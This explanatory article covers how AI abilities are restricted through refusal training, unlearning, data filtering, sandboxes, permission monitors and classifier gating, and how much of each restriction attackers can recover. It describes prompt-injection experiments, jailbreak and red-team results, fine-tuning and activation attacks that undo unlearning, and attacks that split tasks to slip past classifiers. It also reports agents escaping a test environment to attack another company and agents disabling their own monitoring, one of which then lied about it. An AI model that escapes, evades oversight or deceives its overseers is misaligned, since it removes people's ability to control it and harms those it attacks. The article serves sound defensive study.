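# Restricting what an AI model can do: what access controls, refusal training and unlearning leave recoverable

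## What does it mean for a restricted ability to survive?

Developers restrict what their AI models do, mainly to keep people from using them to make weapons or break into computers. They can put a barrier around the model, such as an isolated environment to run it in, a filter on questions and answers, or a check on who is asking. They can also change the model itself by training it to decline, training a piece of knowledge out of it, or keeping the relevant text out of its training data. In ordinary use these methods look alike, because the user doesn't get the dangerous answer, but they differ in whether the model could still produce it, who could make it do so, and how much effort that would take.

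### Weights, training and activations

The models at issue are mostly large language models (LLMs), which continue text. An LLM's core is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that might come next. The numbers that determine this function are called the model's weights, or parameters, and even a small model today has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

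In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. For models like those tested in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), that text included all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites. Nobody selects individual skills at this stage, and anything that helps predict the text can end up in the weights, including knowledge of both cookery and virology.

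Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model, usually on far less data. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues left the original weights frozen and trained a small correction beside them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is tiny. In GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers; with $r = 4$, $B$ and $A$ hold about 98,000 between them. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that stores the result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. So a person who wants to share a modified version of a public model may need to pass on only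 a very small file.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes, layer by layer, while it processes a particular text. Unlike the model's weights, they change from one question to the next. Researchers can read activations, for instance by training a simple classifier (a "probe") to predict from them which answer is true, and can alter them in the middle of a computation.

### Exhibiting an ability and possessing it

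Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, separate two claims that are easy to run together. A system *exhibits* an ability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the ability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. Their example is translating single French words into English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable; pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not. An ability is *hidden* from someone when a working prompt exists and that person does not know it. (The models in their title have such a gap by design: they perform well only when the prompt contains a password.)

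Working prompts sometimes turn up late. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reported that putting "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic problems, with no change to its weights. Anyone who had tested the model with only the plain prompt would have concluded that it could barely solve them.

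This is why it is so hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. One good prompt can show that the ability is there, but showing that it is absent means ruling out every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that testers find by prompting is therefore only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. A model can also fail because of the test, even when it has the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows the distinction between competence and performance from cognitive science, and gives the example of a base model that cannot reply in the format a test requires but still assigns the right completion a higher probability.

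A wrong answer does not reveal much about whether an ability survives, because a model that conceals the right answer and a model that never learned it can produce the same output. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) examines the model's activations instead. Concealed answers could still be read from the activations, while unlearning that removed the ability also erased this trace. But a model trained specifically to obscure its activations defeated the method, so failing to find an answer there does not show that the model lacks it.

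Some definitions of ability include more than what prompting can bring out. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its early programming model Codex, counts a model as capable of a task if fine-tuning it on much less data than pretraining used, or editing the model directly, would get it to perform the task. The technique must draw on something latent and add nothing new. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose roughly that a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

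The choice of definition matters for a model that answers no dangerous question under any prompt but answers most of them after training on eight examples. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the model does not have the ability, though they acknowledge that their definition leaves out what fine-tuning could easily elicit. Under the Codex definition, the model is probably capable, if the eight examples elicited the ability rather than taught it. It is clearer to use "ability" in the narrow sense and to state separately what fine-tuning recovers and how much effort that takes.

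### From the barrier to the training data

The outermost restrictions limit what a running model can access. A sandbox is an isolated environment, and permissions are rules, enforced by other software, about which tools and files the model may use and which actions it may take. A model in a sandbox without a network connection can still write an attack program but cannot send it anywhere. The next layer consists of classifier safeguards, which are separate systems that check requests or answers and block some of them, and account checks, which decide who gets which kind of access.

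All of these leave the weights unchanged, so Harding and Sharadin treat filters, hidden instructions and connected tools as conditions around the model, and the core function as the model proper. They add that a feature of the surroundings counts as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations. This rule is sensible, but its answer depends on a person's access to the model. The filter is always there for a customer who can reach the model only through the company's website, but it is absent for someone with a copy of the weights.

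Refusal training changes a model's weights so that it declines certain requests, but it mainly changes the response. Proud and Fram (2026) write in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that an attacker with the weights can strip refusals with a small fine-tuning run or a single edit, because the underlying abilities remain in the parameters. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge or skill itself. The developer trains the model using two datasets: a forget set, whose effect should be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same.

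With data filtering, the innermost restriction, the developer leaves the material out before pretraining begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text without documents related to biological threats. Even those models could answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. By the test of Greenblatt and colleagues, this is the dictionary case, and the models do not possess the knowledge. But filtering offers little reassurance about a model with a search engine, which could find such passages.

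### Who could get it back, and at what cost

| Who | What they can do | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A user with prompts | Reword requests, add examples, try many variations | Every restriction the developer has put in place |
| A customer who can fine-tune | Train the model on chosen data through the developer's service, then prompt it | Outer barriers, any screening of the training data, and whatever weight changes survive the training |
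| A holder of the weights | Fine-tune freely, edit weights, read and alter activations, run the model without filters | Only what the weights themselves lack |
| The developer | All of the above, with the unrestricted version and the original training data to hand | Its own rules, and the law |

The holder of the weights may have downloaded them legitimately or stolen them, and in either case the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer that uses unlearning to remove a skill from the version it sells may also keep the earlier version. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, recommend serving that earlier version to approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

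"Recoverable" on its own is not a useful word, because with enough data and computing power anyone can train the ability from nothing. Proud and Fram make this their starting point. No change to the weights can make recovery impossible, so the practical goal is to make it expensive without ruining useful neighbouring skills. Leaving out a term for numerical precision, their condition for a successful removal is

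$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\; f \in \mathcal{F}} M_f\big(a(\theta)\big) \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta U_{\text{retain}} \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the edited weights, $\mathcal{A}(B)$ for all attacks within a budget $B$, and $\mathcal{F}$ for the ways of asking the question. To pass, the model must keep its score $M$ on the unwanted ability below a threshold $\tau$ under the worst combination of attack and question format, while the loss of other abilities stays below $\epsilon$. Whether it passes can depend on $B$.

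Researchers state attack budgets in training steps, examples, tokens or hours of computing. O'Brien and colleagues describe their fine-tuning attacks as larger than those in the related work they compared. The attacks used 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, while pretraining had used 550 billion tokens, roughly 1,800 times as many. Reported resistance also depends on who does the testing. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for stress-testing models against such tampering, repeats an observation from earlier work that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred.

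### The recovery share

A simple fraction makes results easier to compare:

$$\text{recovery share} = \frac{\text{score after the test} - \text{restricted score}}{\text{original score} - \text{restricted score}}.$$

Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and 30% after unlearning. Someone then fine-tunes it on a hundred examples, and the score rises to 60%. Fine-tuning has recovered 30 of the 40 lost points, a recovery share of 0.75. If they had only tried prompts and reached 34%, the share would be 0.10. The share means little without knowing how much effort the attempt took, and it is erratic when the restriction removed only a few points. It can exceed 1 if fine-tuning raises the score above its original level.

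Che and colleagues' results show how much the recovery share depends on the attacker's access. They used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of dual-use biology from Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The method that best balanced forgetting with general usefulness lowered accuracy on a biology test from 70% to 26%. The strongest prompt-based attack raised accuracy to 28%, a recovery share of about 0.05, while the strongest attack on activations or weights raised it to 66%, a share of about 0.91. The unlearning would therefore have looked successful to someone who could only prompt the model, even though someone with the weights could have reversed most of it. Proud and Fram tested the newer Qwen3 models and still found no method that both withstood attack and spared neighbouring skills.

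### WMDP and MMLU

The biology test in that experiment was part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues built for more than $200,000. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry have four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. The question count is 3,668 in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* and 4,157 in another version of the paper. Experts wrote questions about the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge and about topics close to it, and removed anything they judged sensitive.

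To test such a proxy, Li and colleagues compared it with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models each scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy as a measure of factual knowledge, but not of practical skill. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning to combine the facts into the steps of making a weapon. They consider a low score more informative, since the model then probably lacks the necessary knowledge.

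Researchers usually pair WMDP with a test of the abilities that should remain, commonly Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU). Hendrycks and colleagues created MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and they estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, an unlearning paper from November 2026, still reports results on both WMDP and MMLU.

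MMLU averages accuracy over 57 subjects, so it can hide a good deal of damage to a few of them. When Li and colleagues applied unlearning for biology and cybersecurity to a 7-billion-parameter model, its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its accuracy fell steeply in virology and computer security, the subjects nearest the target. MMLU's multiple-choice format can also hide damage, because a model that can barely write may still pick the right letter. One of the methods that Che and colleagues tested lowered MMLU from 64% to 52%, but it lowered the score for longer written answers from 0.78 to 0.13 out of 1.

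Multiple-choice tests can also overstate a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and built a version that scores each answer separately so that the model cannot compare options. In a recovery test, altering the activations of their filtered models considerably raised the multiple-choice score but not the separate-answer score, so they suspect that the attack improved test-taking rather than knowledge.

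A test can also miss an ability that survives. Proud and Fram trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse certain geography questions, and it refused all 159 in their test. They then had a weaker model propose candidate answers and asked the refusing model whether each one was correct. When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing model picked it about 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. This was no use as an attack, since the weaker model's own most frequent answers did slightly better over all 159 questions. But it showed that the refusing model could still recognize most of the correct answers, even though a test that only asked the questions directly would have given it a score of zero.

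## What does a sandbox or a permission leave intact?

A language model only produces text. To send an email, run a program or pay a bill, it needs other software to turn part of that text into an action. An agent is a model that works this way in a loop. The software sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, and the model replies with a proposed call, such as the name of a payment function and an amount. The software runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model for its next reply.

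A permission check sits between the proposal and the action. In FORGE, a monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, software outside the model holds back each sensitive call, gathers facts about it and tests them against a written policy. One of the rules is

$$\text{Deny}(a) \leftarrow \text{ExternalSend}(a) \wedge \text{Tainted}(a) \wedge \text{HasSecret}(a).$$

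The monitor blocks an action that would send something to an outside recipient, depends on untrusted input and carries sensitive data. To check the last two conditions, it traces everything that may have influenced the action, so a secret file that the agent read ten steps earlier still counts. A denial overrides any rule that allows the call, and the operator chooses the default for calls that no rule covers. After a denial, the tool does not run, and the agent gets an error message with the reason. The agent can then retry, choose another action or stop, as *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes for a similar checkpoint.

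Palumbo and colleagues compared the monitor with a warning in the agent's prompt. They gave the agent a document containing a planted instruction to email top-secret material to an outsider. With only the warning, the agent sent the material in all five trials, and with the monitor in place it never did. Five trials are few, but the result is to be expected, because the monitor works whether or not the model detects the planted instruction.

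### Least privilege and confinement

These ideas are half a century old. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits David Edwards of the US National Security Agency with the principle, under which a program should have only the privileges it needs to do its job. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made it one of eight design principles. They also wanted the system to check every access to every object, and to refuse access unless someone had granted it.

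Least privilege is hard to apply to AI agents because the access an agent needs depends on what its user asks for next. So people usually give an agent more access than any one task requires, as Alhindi (2026) points out in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without letting the program pass the data to its owner. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as files and messages, but a program can also encode information in its bill, or in how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can detect. Lampson called the effect on load a covert channel, since nobody intended it to carry information. Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but he thought this impractical. The confined program needs some outside software, and the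 customer has to trust that software. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts that must work correctly for a restriction to hold. In FORGE, these are the code that intercepts actions, tracks what influenced them and evaluates the policy.

Lampson also observed that "being confined is not an intrinsic property of a program" but a constraint that someone imposes while it runs. The same is true of a language model in a sandbox. If a sandboxed agent fails to reach a website, the failure is evidence about the sandbox rather than about what the model has learned.

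### One agent with three sets of tools

A simplified version of Alhindi's running example, the accounts office of a small firm, shows the effect of permissions. Suppose the firm uses one model to handle suppliers' invoices, with the same weights and instructions throughout.

| Tools | What the agent can do itself | What a person can do with its answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Explain how to match an invoice to an order, and check documents that the user pastes in | Make a payment that the agent has drafted |
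| Read-only access to the mailbox and company records | Find the invoices and pick out those that match no order | Pay the suppliers and amounts that the agent lists |
| Read access and payments | Find, check and pay the invoices | Review what the agent has done |

The agent would score zero on a test that counts paid invoices unless it had the payment tool. With no tools, it would also score zero on a test that counts correctly matched invoices, but if someone pasted in the documents, it should do about as well as it does with read access. The scores change only because the tools determine what text the model receives and what happens to the text it produces.

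Permissions therefore limit an agent's effects on files, networks and accounts, but they don't limit its knowledge, its reasoning or its answer, which a person can act on. This may be enough for the accounts office, since a drafted payment moves no money. Permissions do little against someone who wants instructions for making a weapon, because that person needs only text from the model. Classifiers and account checks are meant to block that text.

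Alhindi ran a two-condition version of this comparison on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tasks, such as paying a bill. It also tests resistance to prompt injection by planting an attacker's instructions in the data that the tools return. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and saw the same prompt and list of functions in both conditions. In one condition, the surrounding system would run any function. In the other, it would run only those that the task needed. Without an attack, the agent completed 68% of the tasks with every function available and 58% with the limited set, but with only 37 tasks, this difference could be chance. The limits cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 48% to 7%.

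Under attack, the model still tried to call functions outside its limited set 2,095 times. The system refused every call, but the model itself had not become more careful. The system sent each request over the network to a different machine, where the weights were hosted.

The 7% figure somewhat overstates the barrier's strength, because a fooled model does not always make every call that an attack requires. Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every required call. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases with every function available, and limiting the permissions stopped 73% of its attacks. The 73% is a best case, because Alhindi took each list of permitted functions from the benchmark's own solution to the task. Someone setting permissions before knowing the task would probably allow more functions.

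### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, also controls how information moves between tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, policies allow or deny the call based on these labels.

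Suppose a user wants to send Bob the time of a meeting, and Bob's address is in a chat channel. The program reads the channel, uses the quarantined model to extract the address, and sends the message. An attacker may have posted instructions in the channel, but the privileged model never receives them, so they cannot add a step to the program. They might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. That address carries a label marking it as from the channel, and a policy can block messages to such addresses. The same policy would also block messages to Bob's real address, so these restrictions can interfere with useful work.

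In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well teams of agents perform when each agent runs under CaMeL. They used no policies, so their results reflect only the separation of planning from untrusted data. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model must write its program before it sees any tool's output.

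On a version of AgentDojo for teams, CaMeL reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the reduction came from two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might have worked.

How many tasks an agent can still complete also depends on the policy. When Palumbo and colleagues added FORGE's policy to an agent on AgentDojo, task completion fell from 83.7% to 62.5% and successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. With a more conventional information-flow policy, security was similar but the agent completed only 33.2% of its tasks.

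### How the restriction ends

A sandbox or a permission doesn't change the model behind it, so the only effort needed to recover an ability is in getting past the barrier. The whole ability then comes back at once, without examples or training, and the recovery share is 1 by construction.

Attackers can often do harm using only actions the policy permits. About half of the attacks that succeeded against Alhindi's limited agents used the function for sending money. The agents needed this function to pay bills, and their permission to use it did not restrict who received the money. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that 18 attacks in 609 test cases succeeded despite enforcement, four of them because the policy was incomplete.

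Gaps are harder to spot in a team of agents. In Alhindi's accounts office, no single agent combined untrusted input, private data and the power to act, but a note planted in an email still passed from agent to agent. It reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs and led it to change a supplier's bank details in 7. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the email with a simple parser that passed on only four fields from each invoice, and no bank details changed in another 40 runs.

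Isolation can also fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that text one CaMeL agent handled safely as data could reach the next agent as an instruction. Every successful attack on their individually protected agents worked this way, and none succeeded after the researchers closed the gap.

Isolation has also failed outside research benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, in what OpenAI called the first known autonomous AI cyberattack. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The four newest cases all happened in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that a mistake that wrongly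 allows access may go unnoticed in normal use, whereas one that wrongly refuses access is soon noticed because it stops somebody's work.

Someone may also grant a permission later. *Agentao* (2026) describes an agent system whose permission check can allow a call, deny it or ask for confirmation, so one approval can make an action possible in the middle of a task. Agents can also misjudge what people have permitted. In October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of them then falsely denied it. Evidently no rule outside the model stopped the agents from acting on their own reading of the instructions.

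After the earlier incidents, OpenAI improved how it grades models' behaviour in training, but much of its response concerned the barrier. It strengthened its security controls, extended its monitoring and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

### Inspection and proof

A sandbox or a permission can fail all at once, but people can check it in ways that they cannot check a model's weights. Saltzer and Schroeder advised keeping protection mechanisms small and simple so that they can be checked. Ordinary use will not expose an unwanted way in, so someone has to inspect the code line by line, which is practical only if the code is short.

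Alhindi's agents run on seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Computer-checked mathematical proofs show that seL4's code does what its specification requires, and that a component can change only what its permissions let it change and learn only what they let it read. The guarantee doesn't depend on which program runs inside the component, so it would also hold for a much more capable model.

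CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, formally checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. It translates the program that CaMeL's privileged model has written into a finite set of states and checks every path through them. A company might require that no agent disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks that rule, CaMeLoT returns the path to the model, which tries to repair the plan. The translation simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

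Nothing similar exists for the claim that a model lacks an ability, because nobody has specified what each of its weights should do.

The proofs still do not cover the whole barrier. The seL4 proofs apply to particular configurations, assume that the hardware works and the system starts correctly, and leave out timing channels, which are similar to Lampson's covert channels. Alhindi's prototype used a configuration that the proofs do not cover, and it also relies on unverified drivers, tools and set-up code. FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action, and it does not protect against a policy that permits something unsafe. Even a flawless kernel would have let Alhindi's agents send money to the attacker, because the policy gave them access to that function.

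## What remains when classifiers and account checks decide who gets an answer?

A developer can withhold dangerous answers from the public but still give them to security teams by putting a classifier between users and the model, and relaxing it for vetted accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but its classifiers pass most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 is available only to vetted users, for whom Anthropic lifts some of the classifiers. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with them.

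Fable and Mythos allow an unusually clean comparison because they differ only in the software around the model and in who may use it. Unlearning, by contrast, changes the weights, so a lower score afterwards may partly reflect general damage to the model.

### How Fable 5 reroutes a request

A probe first checks all traffic by reading the model's activations. If it flags a conversation, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it, and the system uses both results to decide whether to allow or block the conversation. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, which are programs that try to break safeguards to find weaknesses. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it expects widespread abuse to come through such tasks.

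In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request to Fable 5 goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, and the user sees a notice. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason unless they have turned on the same fallback. At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any rerouting.

### What the fallback takes away

Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. In several of the tests, the model has to produce an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to take control of it.

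| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: progress towards exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | Classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs |
| Firefox 147: working exploits built from known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% | No separate score |
| OSS-Fuzz: finding a flaw without hints and using it to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | No separate score |
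| CyberGym: reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | No separate score |

Anthropic describes Fable 5's cyber performance as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, but it inferred this from how consistently the classifiers fired and did not measure it. On ExploitBench, the classifiers took an average of 27 turns, out of a budget of 300, to flag a run, so Fable 5, the stronger model, usually got some way into the task first. When Anthropic ran cyber tests with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests instead of passing them on, the model made no progress, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests.

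How much a Fable user loses when rerouted to Opus 4.8 depends on the task. Opus 4.8 reproduces known flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 does, but it rarely turns a Firefox crash into a working exploit. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning to complete the high-risk requests, which is roughly true of the Firefox test but plainly false of CyberGym. Opus 4.8 also has blocking safeguards, so a rerouted user may get less than the table suggests. The gap looks smaller in biology, where Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40% on the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a test of biological problem-solving.

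The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks. The model took over a small corporate network from start to finish in 6 of 10 attempts, although the network had weak security and nobody defending it.

All of this ability is still in Fable 5. Someone who kept the classifiers quiet through a whole Firefox task should succeed about 88% of the time instead of about 9%, a recovery share of 1. (This assumes that Mythos 5 was not holding back in the tests, which Anthropic checked separately.)

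### Attempts to get past the classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should have stopped. Many jailbreaks work for only one task. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work for most or all tasks in an area.

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said that a bug bounty, a contest that pays people for breaking a safeguard, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, however, contestants spent roughly 1,000 hours attacking Opus 4.8, which was protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. They made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Contestants could not automate their attacks through the API, or return to an earlier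 point in a conversation after a block and try different wording.

Anthropic's automated red-teamer had up to 400 turns to get a target model through a short hacking task. It could rewind the conversation and split the task into pieces. It succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each behind its usual safeguards, and on 5% with Fable 5.

AISI's experts needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to take several malicious steps in a row as an agent, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still improving the attack when Fable 5 came out, and they cautioned that the time and effort they spent did not measure its relative robustness. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and none worked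 on any harmful request. AISI probably got further because it built its own jailbreak, whereas Anthropic could prepare for the public ones.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got furthest on a realistic task. Using Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, its testers exploited a Firefox flaw. They had developed their method against an earlier version of the safeguards and spent five days adapting it to the final one.

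The safeguards therefore failed sooner for single answers than for long tasks. This is tolerable for hacking, where much of the danger lies in long sequences of actions, but would be less tolerable in a field where one good answer is enough to cause harm.

### The suspension in June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

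Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of them, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. By this account, the Amazon researchers got past the classifiers but obtained nothing that required Fable 5. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the jailbreak got answers only to requests within that margin.

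Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, but it is right to compare what an attacker can do with a jailbreak to what they could do without it, because the difference is what the jailbreak recovered. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it takes an attacker further beyond existing tools, works for more tasks, takes less effort to turn into an attack, or is easier to find.

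Mythos 5 returned first, for a set of US organisations that the government approved on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, confirmed the change. A new classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

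### The 5.1 and 5.2 releases

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again with identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5.1 produced working Firefox exploits in 98% of trials. Fable 5.1 still sent flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, which produced them in 8.8%. The gap between the public and vetted versions had therefore grown from about 80 percentage points to about 89, so if the classifiers failed, users would gain more hacking capability than they would have in June.

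Anthropic also loosened the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders usually have. Anthropic bars it from looking for them in compiled programs because attackers more often work with those. The new classifiers block defensive coding much less often than Fable 5's did at launch, and they withstood attack about as well in Anthropic's internal test.

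Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete exploit from it alone. In 10 sessions, the testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as a fix and a test for the fix, without revealing the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided. If so, the sessions recovered little, but they do point to a limit of classifiers, which never receive the whole attack when each request is acceptable on its own and the attacker assembles the pieces elsewhere.

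The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as the same underlying model and announces larger verification programmes for security and life-science organisations. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), an independent commentary on the new system card, likewise finds no difference except Mythos's more permissive safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's apps now send flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but still send hacking requests to Opus 4.8.

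### The cost in harmless work

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a lower score for Fable 5 on ordinary tasks shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. The classifiers interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those. Opus 4.8 working alone scored 82.7%, so Mythos 5 led it by 5.3 points and Fable 5 led it by only 1.6.

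On most other tests the loss in performance was small. Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software repairs, against 80.3% for Mythos 5, and the two tied on a test of computer use. In a recent result on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

Such averages omit tasks that the classifiers block entirely. Anthropic did not report a separate Fable 5 score on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task.

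### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI has also limited access to parts of its strongest model, Astra. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. The company planned a general release but kept the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers.

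Astra's safeguards interrupt flagged work, whereas Anthropic's usually hand it to another model. In ChatGPT, a user may have to review the flagged action, and through the API the task stops. OpenAI warned that these interruptions could also affect long tasks unrelated to security. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, so a refusal may come from the weights or from the safeguards around the model. Outsiders cannot tell which as easily as they can with Fable and Mythos.

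The restricted models' scores are hard to compare. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but each company used its own set of tasks.

These barriers hold back capabilities like those OpenAI's models used to break into Hugging Face in July. The models escaped during a test for which the company had switched off its production safeguards. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

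### Wrong approvals, theft and copying

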